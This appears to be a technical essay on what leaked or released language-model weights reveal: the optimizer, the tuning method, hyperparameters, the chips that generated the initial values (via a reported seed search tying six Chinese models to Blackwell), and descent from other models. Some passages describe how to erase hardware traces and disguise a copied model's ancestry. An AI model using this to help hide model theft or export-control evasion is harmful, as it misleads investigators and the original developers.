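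The singular values of finished weights differ between models trained with Muon and models trained with AdamW. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compares the query, key and value matrices of 500-million-parameter LLaMA models trained with each optimizer, and finds that Muon constrains the singular values while AdamW does not. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports higher stable rank and entropy for Muon in all three types of matrix throughout training. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon's spectra were also flatter on average over ten random seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due to the initial weights.

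The same pattern appears outside language models, but less consistently. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) studied three networks that classify three-dimensional shapes and found that Muon gave higher ranks than Adam in most layers. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW's stable rank collapsed in a small language model but not in a small image model. An analyst would therefore need reference models trained on similar data rather than a single rank cut-off for every network.

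The length of training can also make the difference harder to see. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* found that under AdamW, the rank of output matrices that start at zero was still rising at the end of the run, so a long AdamW run could have a flatter spectrum than a short one. Weight decay also affects the spectrum. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), the largest singular values matched across models of different widths when weight decay rose with the square root of width.

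The spectrum is in one respect better evidence of the optimizer than weight size, because multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its RMS but not its stable rank or entropy. A developer who simply rescaled the queries and keys would therefore not hide the optimizer. Size is also a poor way to tell Muon from AdamW, since one widely used version of Muon scales its updates to an RMS of 0.2, close to AdamW's 0.23.

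Nobody appears to have publicly identified an undisclosed optimizer from a model's spectrum. Teaching slides from the INK Lab at the University of Southern California describe the problem as "not yet researched" and suggest looking for models whose singular values vary little. Only a few optimizers are likely candidates, since *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) found that every disclosed optimizer among 28 leading language models was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

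A first test could use models whose optimizers are public, such as Moonlight, which Moonshot AI trained with Muon. Existing comparisons mostly use pairs of models that differ only in the optimizer. A leaked model has no such counterpart, so the optimizer's effect on the weights would have to be larger than the effects of developers' other choices. Muon models also use AdamW for some weights, at least the biases, so an analyst would have to examine the large matrices separately.

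### What changes during tuning

If the base model is public, an analyst can subtract its weights from those of the tuned version. The difference shows where and how much tuning changed the model, and may help recover some of the tuning texts.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the weights. Supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed 85–94%. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices.

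The other common method is to train a low-rank adapter and add it to the base model. An adapter of rank 16 changes almost every number in each large matrix it covers, but the difference between the changed matrix and the original has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

| Tuning method | Weights changed | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5–30% | Nearly full |
| Supervised tuning of all weights | 85–94% | Usually high |
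| Adapter of rank 16 | Nearly all, in the matrices it covers | At most 16 before rounding |

The third pattern is the most distinctive, since ordinary training is very unlikely to produce thousands of singular values of exactly zero. Developers often leave some types of matrix out of an adapter, and those matrices stay identical to the base model's. The rank found this way is only a lower limit on the adapter's rank, because an adapter may not use all its directions. Merging two rank-8 adapters could also produce a difference that looks like a single rank-16 adapter.

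Rounding could explain much of the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning. Most developers release weights in BF16, which spaces values near 0.02 about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 has to move by at least half that distance, 0.00006, before the stored number changes. Each AdamW step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The weight therefore needs about 60 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is typical of reinforcement learning, but only about six at 0.00001, which is more typical of supervised tuning.

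Many of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have moved slightly during training and then been rounded back to their old values. Near 0.001, the possible values are 16 times closer together, so a weight needs only about four steps at the lower rate to change. If rounding is the main cause, small weights should change far more often than large ones, which an analyst could check in minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which hides some changes in the smallest weights.

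Mukherjee and colleagues suspect another cause of the sparse changes, which is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text close to what it already writes. If so, supervised tuning on the model's own answers could also leave sparse changes, which an analyst might mistake for the result of reinforcement learning. So a sparse difference is better evidence of gentle tuning than of any particular algorithm.

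Developers often use supervised tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Subtracting the base model's weights from the finished model's then gives the sum of both changes, and the dense changes from supervised tuning hide the sparse ones from reinforcement learning. To separate them, an analyst would need a checkpoint saved between the two stages, which a leak of a finished model is unlikely to include.

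Rounding does less damage to the evidence of an adapter, provided the adapter's changes are large enough to survive. For example, a rank-16 adapter might change each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by about 0.0002, where the weights themselves are around 0.02. If the change's 16 nonzero singular values are equal, each is about 0.2. Rounding to BF16 adds an error of about 0.000035 per weight, and a random matrix of such errors has singular values of up to about 0.0045. The adapter's 16 values would still stand out clearly, even though the other 4,080 would no longer be zero.

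Coarser quantisation loses much more of the small changes in weights. At five bits per weight, as in the largest Miqu file, most changes of 0.0002 would disappear, and rounding the base model in the same way would not recover them. If the base model was never public, its weights cannot be subtracted at all.

### Solving for the regularisation setting

With the training data, an analyst can sometimes calculate a setting exactly. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, studied models that minimise a sum of two terms:

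L(w) + λR(w)

Here L is the error on the training data, R is a penalty on large weights, and λ is a regularisation setting that controls the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, a small change in any weight has no effect on the total, so the gradient is zero:

∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0

An attacker who knows the weights, the data and the form of both terms can calculate both gradients, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Every weight gives one equation for it. Since a real model is never exactly at the minimum, the equations disagree slightly, and Wang and Gong find the best overall fit by least squares:

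λ = −(a · b) / (a · a)

where a is the gradient of the penalty and b is the gradient of the error.

A model with one weight shows how this works. It predicts y as wx, its error is the sum of (y − wx)² over the data, and its penalty is w². The training data consists of two points, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 3. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (1×2 + 2×3) / (1² + 2² + λ) = 8 / (5 + λ)

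If the developer chose λ = 3, the finished weight is 1. An attacker who has the weight and the data can solve 1 = 8 / (5 + λ) and recover λ = 3.

The model file alone doesn't reveal λ, because different values of λ can produce the same weight on different data. If the two points were x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 1 with y = 1, the equation would be w = 3 / (2 + λ), and a weight of 1 would mean that λ = 1.

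Wang and Gong assumed that the attacker has the training data, which is realistic because some companies train models on a customer's own data and keep the settings secret. The customer could train a model cheaply on a small part of the data, calculate λ, and then train on the rest without paying the company to search for a good setting. They tested the attack on methods ranging from linear regression to small neural networks, and demonstrated it on Amazon's service.

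They also tested rounding the weights as a defence, which made the estimates less accurate but did not protect every kind of model. In the example above, a developer who chose λ = 3.33 would get a weight of 0.96. If the developer rounded it to 1.0, the attacker would calculate λ = 3 instead.

The biggest obstacle to applying Wang and Gong's method to a leaked language model is getting the training data. DeepSeek, for example, has not released V4's. The method also needs a gradient close to zero, but developers usually stop training a language model well before it reaches a minimum. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the finished weights don't minimise a fixed sum of error and penalty. Even with all of DeepSeek's data, an analyst would have to replace Wang and Gong's equation with one that includes AdamW's running averages, which the released files leave out.

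## Can weights reveal the random seed and the chips used?

Training starts from random numbers, and some of them remain in the finished files. Land and Bartolo used the embedding rows of tokens that hardly appeared in training to find gaps in a model's training data. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used surviving initial values to work out which chips had generated them.

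DePue's Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, came out on 12 November. It concludes that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group started out on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States requires a licence to export those chips to China, and nobody has reported such a licence. DePue used only published weights, so someone with a leaked model could use the same method.

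### How a chip leaves a pattern

A computer generates "random" numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from an input called the random seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch uses a generator named Philox. To fill a large tensor quickly, the chip divides the work among many threads, which run in parallel and each produce their own sequence of numbers. Thread 0 fills position 0, thread 1 fills position 1, and so on. Once every thread has filled one position, thread 0 fills the next free one and the cycle repeats.

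In simplified form, the number at position p is

x = F(seed, p mod T, ⌊p/T⌋)

Here F is the generator and T is the number of threads. The remainder p mod T identifies the thread, and ⌊p/T⌋ is how many numbers that thread has already produced.

T depends on the chip. For a large tensor, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The last column below shows how many rows separate one thread's consecutive numbers in a matrix with 4,096 columns, such as LLaMA-7B's embedding matrix.

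| Nvidia chips | Cores | Threads | Rows between a thread's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 66 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 74 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 76 |

The numbers that fill row 100 (counting from zero) on a Hopper chip fill row 108 on a B200 and row 110 on a GB200. Only the first 66 rows are the same on all three. LLaMA-7B's matrix has 32,000 rows, so an analyst who had the right seed but assumed the wrong generation of chip would get about 0.2% of it right.

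A tensor with fewer numbers than there are threads gets all its values in one pass, so it carries no trace of the chip. The pattern also can't distinguish chips with the same number of cores. This limitation matters for the Hopper family, because US rules treat its chips differently. According to Owen, Nvidia can now export the H200 to China under certain conditions, including a 25% tariff. DePue's report relies on the developers' own disclosures when it names the H800 for older models.

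### Which values survive training

The best-preserved numbers are in the embedding rows of tokens that never appeared in the training text. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, a Russian account of the work, that DePue used physical chips to check 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and 13 from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

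These rows can remain recognizable despite weight decay. At LLaMA-7B's learning rates and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused row would shrink to about a sixtieth of its original length over the whole run. But all its numbers would shrink by the same factor, so their correlation with the original values would stay close to 1.

Most weights do change during training, but Owen quotes DePue's finding that they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their initial values. If LLaMA-7B's weights began with a spread of 0.02, the AdamW calculations in the previous section suggest that shrinkage would leave an initial component of about 0.0003 in weights whose final size is about 0.022. The correlation between initial and final values would then be only about 0.015. That is too small to detect in a single row, but a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights, and a correlation of 0.015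 across that many weights is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

The same averaging makes the method fairly tolerant of rounding. Even Miqu's five-bit files should keep nearly all of whatever correlation the original weights had, since the rounding errors are small and mostly unrelated to the initial values.

Rows whose initial values survived training also let an analyst directly measure a hyperparameter, the spread of those values. The 0.02 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's configuration file is only weak evidence of that spread. Weight decay would shrink the measured spread, but if the recovered seed reproduces a row without rescaling, decay can't have affected that row.

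### Searching for the seed

The search tries combinations of a seed and a layout (how the work is divided among threads). For each combination, a program generates the numbers that the chip would have produced and compares them with the model's weights, position by position. Philox can calculate any number in a sequence without calculating the earlier ones, so the program can test a combination on a small sample of positions. DePue kept the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it, unchanged, on weights the search had not used.

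Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the search covered less than a millionth of the possible seeds. It could still succeed because engineers tend to type a small number or keep the default. It would very probably have missed a seed that software picked at random from the full range.

Trying so many combinations also creates a risk of false matches, and the report's sigma figures measure how far each match exceeds that risk. One sigma is the typical size of the score that unrelated numbers get by chance. If the score is based on correlation, it is

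score in sigma = r × √N

where r is the correlation and N is the number of weights compared. A single comparison of unrelated numbers gives a score between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Among 6 trillion comparisons, though, the luckiest will be much higher. DePue puts the best expected chance match at about 8 sigma. The normal curve gives a little over 7, so 8 is a slightly cautious figure.

The six models' best matches score between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reaches 20 sigma. A single comparison of unrelated numbers has about a 3 in 10⁸⁹ chance of reaching 20 sigma, which is still negligible when multiplied by 6 trillion.

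The formula gives about 60 sigma for the estimated correlation of 0.015 in a LLaMA-sized matrix, so faint traces in trained weights could produce scores near the lower end of DePue's range. The top score requires comparing at least 1.9 million numbers, since r can't exceed 1. That score probably comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose 469 rows of 4,096 numbers would give at most 1,386 sigma.

Luck is thus a very poor explanation of the matches. But a high sigma rules out only luck, because other hardware that placed its numbers in the same order as a Blackwell chip would produce just as high a score.

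### Which models matched Blackwell

All four companies have earlier models with the Hopper pattern.

| Company | Latest Hopper match before the change | Blackwell matches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash (148 cores) and V4-Pro (152), April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3 (152), July 2026, and K3.1-Pro (152), November 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3 (148), June 2026 |
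| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash (152), October 2026 |

DeepSeek's two models came out in the same month but have different core counts, so the company apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, which fits Raschka's account that Moonshot built it by training K3 further. The six models therefore come from five separate initializations.

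Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, has both patterns. It uses Moonshot's Hopper-era weights but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Engineers who add a new component to an existing model have to fill it with new random numbers, which carry the pattern of the chip that generated them. In principle, an analyst could use these patterns to work out which parts of a model are older.

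The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0 from Meituan, which says it trained the model on specialised AI chips. The missing pattern is only weak evidence for that, because a model trained on Nvidia chips could also lack one.

### Checks against known hardware

Developers have disclosed the training hardware of 24 of the models that DePue examined, and the method's results matched every disclosure. One of these models is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training and whose weights match 152 cores. A larger test would be hard to assemble because such disclosures are sparse. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found this among the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site.

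Twenty-four correct results out of 24 are good evidence, though a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of doing that well. If nearly all 24 models were trained on Hopper chips, a faulty method that gave "Hopper" as the result too often would also have passed. Nemotron is therefore stronger evidence than a typical case, because the method correctly identified a disclosed Blackwell system.

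DePue also generated the numbers on real chips. According to Antipov, ordinary PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from the recovered seed. This test is the most convincing part of the work because it doesn't depend on DePue's description of how PyTorch arranges its numbers.

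### The AMD alternative

One other chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the Blackwell layouts. Owen reports that DePue got the same arrangement of numbers by configuring it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell the two makers apart, DePue relied on small differences in how their chips perform a single calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 377 of the surviving values would differ between Nvidia and AMD chips. The published weights matched Nvidia's version in 363 cases, AMD's in none, and neither in the other 14.

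The test was inconclusive for the other five models. It requires values that have survived almost exactly, because a weak correlation in trained weights cannot distinguish two numbers that differ only in their last digits. Kimi K3 has 13 surviving rows, which provide far fewer usable values than V4-Flash has.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five models, since a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster in an odd way. This argument is a little weaker for the four models with 152 cores than for MiniMax-M3, with 148. The MI300X has 304 processing units, so an engineer who split each chip into two equal devices would get 152 without trying to imitate Nvidia. Still, four models from three companies would need this explanation, and Nvidia's chips are the usual choice for training. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so companies that used it would still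 have had access to restricted hardware.

### From initial values to training

Many news reports went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware, for example, ran a headline saying that researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips, but the method identifies only where the initial values came from. Unemployment Labs says the pattern supports, but does not prove, the inference that the chips were also used for training.

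The inference is reasonable for a new model, because a training program normally creates the initial values as its first step, on the chips that will do the training. Moving those values to another system is extra work with no obvious benefit. But a team could set up a model on a small test system and train it on a larger one with different chips. It could also start training on Blackwell and finish on other chips, or use several kinds of chip at once.

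The inference can fail completely if a model was built from older weights. Mistral made Miqu by retraining Llama 2, so any surviving values in Miqu would point to the chips on which Meta created Llama 2, not to Mistral's. Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by continuing to train GLM-5, so GLM-5.4's files, if Z.ai releases them, should have GLM-5's pattern even if all the later training ran on Blackwell. A Hopper match in a company's latest model is therefore weak evidence that the company has no Blackwell chips.

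### Location, ownership and the law

The numbers in the weights would be arranged the same way whether a chip was in Shenzhen or Malaysia, and whether the developer bought or rented it. Both routes were under suspicion well before DePue's report. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers took chips from data centres abroad and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The same article reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot's chips were in Thailand. Ferreira's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, according to the US government,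 Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones.

DePue's evidence makes these allegations more credible only about access to Blackwell, and it can't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented. The difference matters legally. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, explained that the controls restricted where a chip was shipped but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a fully compliant data centre in Malaysia. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that new US rules also curb Chinese access to overseas data centres. All six models came out before those rules took effect.

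The weights therefore supplied technical support for existing claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot. The earlier allegations that DePue cites were not about MiniMax or Ant Group.

### Estimating the size of the clusters

The report also estimates how many chips each company used. These figures don't come from the surviving values, which a single chip can reproduce. They come from a standard rule of thumb for the computation in a training run:

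computation = 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

DePue divided the result by 35% of one chip's maximum speed, and then by an assumed training time of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because DeepSeek disclosed its details. The model uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% of its maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, an H800 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 54 days. DePue's version of this calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and the following numbers of Blackwell chips for the newer models, from the largest cluster to the smallest.

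| Model | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The ranges are wide because the estimates depend on the length of the run and the number format. Doubling the assumed length halves the estimated number of chips. Chips also run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. DeepSeek-V3 trained largely in 8 bits, but its chips ran at less than 35% of their 8-bit maximum, so assuming 35% of that maximum would have given about half the true number of chips. The table also assumes that each company trained its model on the kind of chip that created the initial values.

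DePue estimates that the chips cost about $70,000 each, based on a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than $500 million. These figures are for buying the chips, and renting them for three months would have cost far less. The further suggestion that the laboratories have probably spent billions on restricted chips relies on even more assumptions, and nothing in the weights directly supports it.

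### Replication and replies

DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November. By early December, apparently nobody had fully replicated the work and none of the four companies had replied.

Confirming a match is much easier than finding one, because someone who has the recovered seed doesn't need to repeat the search through trillions of combinations. They can download DeepSeek-V4-Flash's embedding matrix, rent a B300 for a few minutes, generate the numbers and compare the rows. The AMD test and the weaker traces in trained weights would take more work to check. Until someone else runs these checks, the case for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the strongest of the six, because its evidence includes hundreds of exactly matching rows, a test on a physical chip and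 results that rule out AMD.

### How a developer could erase the trace

A developer can easily prevent the trace before training by having PyTorch generate the initial values on an ordinary processor, whose method doesn't depend on the number of cores in any AI chip. Drawing the seed at random from all 64-bit numbers would also defeat a search of this kind, but anyone who later learned the seed could still find the pattern in the weights.

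Removing the trace from a finished model takes more care. Overwriting the rows of unused tokens doesn't hurt performance, but it leaves the faint correlation in the trained weights. Adding enough noise to the rest of the model to push a 60-sigma trace below 8 sigma would destroy the model, because the noise would have to be about seven times as large as the weights.

It is more effective to shuffle the positions within every token's vector and rearrange all the tensors to match, which doesn't change the model's answers. A search that compares weights position by position would then find nothing. But an unused row would still contain the same numbers in a different order, so an analyst could sort the row and look for a seed whose sorted output matches it. The developer would therefore have to both shuffle the vectors and overwrite the unused rows.

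DeepSeek evidently did not do this for V4. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, citing Reuters, reports that a US official expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before the release. The official may have meant other kinds of evidence, and DeepSeek may not have known that this kind existed. Now that DePue has published the method, companies that want to hide this evidence can remove it before releasing their models. A thief who copies the files from a company's servers may well get them before they are cleaned.

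## Can weights show that one model was built from another?

Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro share a seed, which shows that initial values can link two models to each other as well as to a chip. Most tests of whether one model was built from another compare their trained weights, so they don't need a seed.

### Why descendants resemble their parents

The order of a network's neurons depends on its random initialization, so weights at the same position in two separately trained models are almost unrelated. When a developer continues training an existing model, the neurons keep their original order. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain that reordering the neurons wouldn't change the model's error, so the gradient never pushes the weights in that direction. This argument holds exactly for the simplest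 optimizers and approximately for AdamW.

The most direct test is to treat each model's weights as one long vector and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 100% if they point the same way and about zero if they are unrelated. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B and 14 other models of the same size in *HuRef* (2023).

| Model | Training | Similarity to LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
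| Alpaca | LLaMA, tuned on instructions | 99.98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaMA descendant, tuned on 5 million image–text pairs | 99.75% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | LLaMA, pretrained further on 20 GB of text | 99.74% |
| Llama 2 | From scratch | 1.51% |
| OpenLLaMA | From scratch | 1.16% |

A similarity of 99.74% means that the difference between the two vectors is only about 7% as long as the vectors themselves.

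Longer retraining weakens the match. Suppose a developer trains an existing model for another 100,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay alone would shrink the old weights to about 37% of their size. If the new updates were random and restored the original size, the similarity would be about 0.37. That is lower than Alpaca's, but for a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights it would still be about 1,500 standard deviations above chance.

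Zeng and colleagues also tried to make a descendant's weights differ from its parent's by tuning LLaMA on Alpaca's data with an added penalty for resembling LLaMA. When the similarity had fallen to 97%, the average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 87% it was close to chance. This is good evidence that crude attempts to make the weights differ ruin the model. It doesn't show that a useful descendant must have similar weights, because a developer can rearrange the weights without harming performance.

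### Changes that hide descent

Several changes to a model's weights make its files look unrelated to the parent's while leaving its answers the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. Each change needs a matching one elsewhere in the network.

| Change | Matching change |
|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons in a feed-forward network | Reorder the inputs of the matrix that follows |
| Reorder the experts | Reorder the router's outputs |
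| Multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix | Multiply that head's part of the output matrix by the inverse |
| Triple one entry of a normalisation vector | Divide the matching weights in the next matrices by three |
| Rotate the vectors that pass between layers | Rotate every matrix that reads or writes them |

The rotation works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. Before the rotation, the developer must move the learned normalisation weights into the matrices that follow. An engineer can do all this in minutes, with no training, and the resulting model looks ordinary.

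Zeng and colleagues' answer was to compare products of matrices in which such changes cancel. One of their three products is

M = X W_q W_kᵀ Xᵀ

where X contains the embedding rows of 4,096 tokens, and W_q and W_k are a layer's query and key matrices. Each entry of M roughly measures how strongly one token would attend to another, ignoring their positions. Since M describes pairs of tokens rather than neurons, it stays the same however the developer orders the dimensions inside the network. The researchers chose tokens that are rare in ordinary text, because later training changes their rows least. With these products, LLaMA's descendants scored between 91% and nearly 100%, while the unrelated models scored 3.2% or less.

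M omits the normalisation vectors, so moving their scale into the query and key matrices would change M. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes further changes that defeat the method. The similarity score also has no natural cut-off. A score of 91% makes descent obvious, but to interpret a score of 10%, an analyst would need to know how often unrelated models score that high.

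### Testing for independence

Zhu and colleagues replace the cut-off with a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started from independent random initial values. Two models count as independent even if they were trained on identical data from different seeds, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

The basic version of the test works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity between models A and B, for example by the distance between their weights.
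2. Shuffle A's neurons at random, with the matching changes that keep its answers the same.
3. Measure the similarity between the shuffled A and B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find where the original similarity ranks.

If the models are independent, training could equally well have produced A's neurons in any of the shuffled orders, so the original order's similarity to B is equally likely to have any rank. If B descends from A, only the original order lines up with B's. With 99 shuffles, ranking first out of 100 gives a p-value of 0.01.

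The test assumes that A's initial values and training treat all neurons alike, as standard methods do. It assumes nothing about B, so a developer who knows how A was trained can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account and still know the risk of a false alarm.

Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching each neuron in A with the most similar neuron in B, using every neuron once. The matching is random if the models are unrelated, but in related models neurons tend to match those in the same position, neuron 1 with neuron 1 and so on. A standard formula converts the agreement between the two orders into a p-value for each layer, and another combines these p-values across layers.

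The researchers tried this on 21 models with LLaMA-7B's architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The results below are from comparing feed-forward weights with those of Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Built from Llama 2? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
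| Llemma | Yes, through Code Llama | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is the hardest of these cases, because it was trained for another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The models' outputs were a much worse guide to ancestry than their weights. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the unrelated LLaMA-7B's did. The same weight test confirmed that Miqu descends from Llama 2 70B.

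To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and dataset but different initial weights and data order. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82, so the test found no significant evidence that the models were related, despite their near-identical training.

A dishonest developer could defeat this version by shuffling the copied model's neurons. A second test still works after shuffling because it uses two matrices that the developer has to shuffle in the same order. In a gated feed-forward network, each neuron has one row in the gate matrix and one in the other widening matrix. The analyst runs text through both models and matches their neurons twice, once by the gate matrix's outputs and once by the other matrix's. If neuron 5 in one model matches neuron 812 in the other both times, and thousands of other neurons also have the same match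 both times, the models are related.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues also tried a fairly strong attack, replacing feed-forward networks in a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with new ones twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still detected the connection in every layer.

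### Aligning two models by their embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein's method, revised in early 2026, needs no text and can usually detect descent from the embedding matrices alone. It takes the tokens that both models share and finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If E and E′ are the two matrices, with one row per shared token, the rotation is

Ũ = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2), where A = E′ᵀE

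For a descendant, Ũ is close to the identity matrix, which rotates nothing, or to a simple reordering if someone shuffled the dimensions. For an unrelated model it is like a random rotation. The method looks for the reordering that best fits Ũ and measures the fit by a number c, which equals the embedding width n for a perfect match. The p-value is then about

p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the number of reorderings the method could have picked. With a width of 896, c must exceed about 102 for the match to count as evidence.

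One experiment shows how well this works after a change of tokenizer. The researchers deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a hidden size of 896, and initialized new ones to zero for a different vocabulary. They then trained the new embeddings along with all the other weights.

| Further training (billions of tokens) | c | p-value | Dimensions matched, out of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
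| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The new embeddings had to work with the old layers, so training arranged their dimensions in the parent's order. Replacing only the tokenizer is therefore unlikely to hide where a model came from.

Noise doesn't help much either. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but c was still 99.8% of its maximum.

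A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ rules out only coincidence, as does a high sigma score in the search for seeds. The chance of a mislabelled file or a programming error is vastly higher than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins, the method classified every pair correctly, while HuRef classified 99.2% correctly. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports perfect results, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. With perfect scores for both, it is hard to tell which method is better. The scores are also little evidence of how well the methods handle deliberate disguise, because Zhang and Goldstein found that the models in LeaFBench had no rearrangement inside their attention layers.

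A disguised model is harder to match to its source. If someone rotates the embeddings by an arbitrary amount, no reordering fits, and the p-value for the embeddings is not significant. The analyst can still recover the rotation, apply it to the matrices inside the layers, and test those. Some checks that take less computation also still work, because a rotation doesn't change the embedding matrix's singular values or the dot product of any two tokens' rows. But Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes may escape their method, and that it can't always recover an arbitrary change to the value and output matrices, so failing to find a match is much weaker evidence than finding one.

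### Pruned, stacked and merged models

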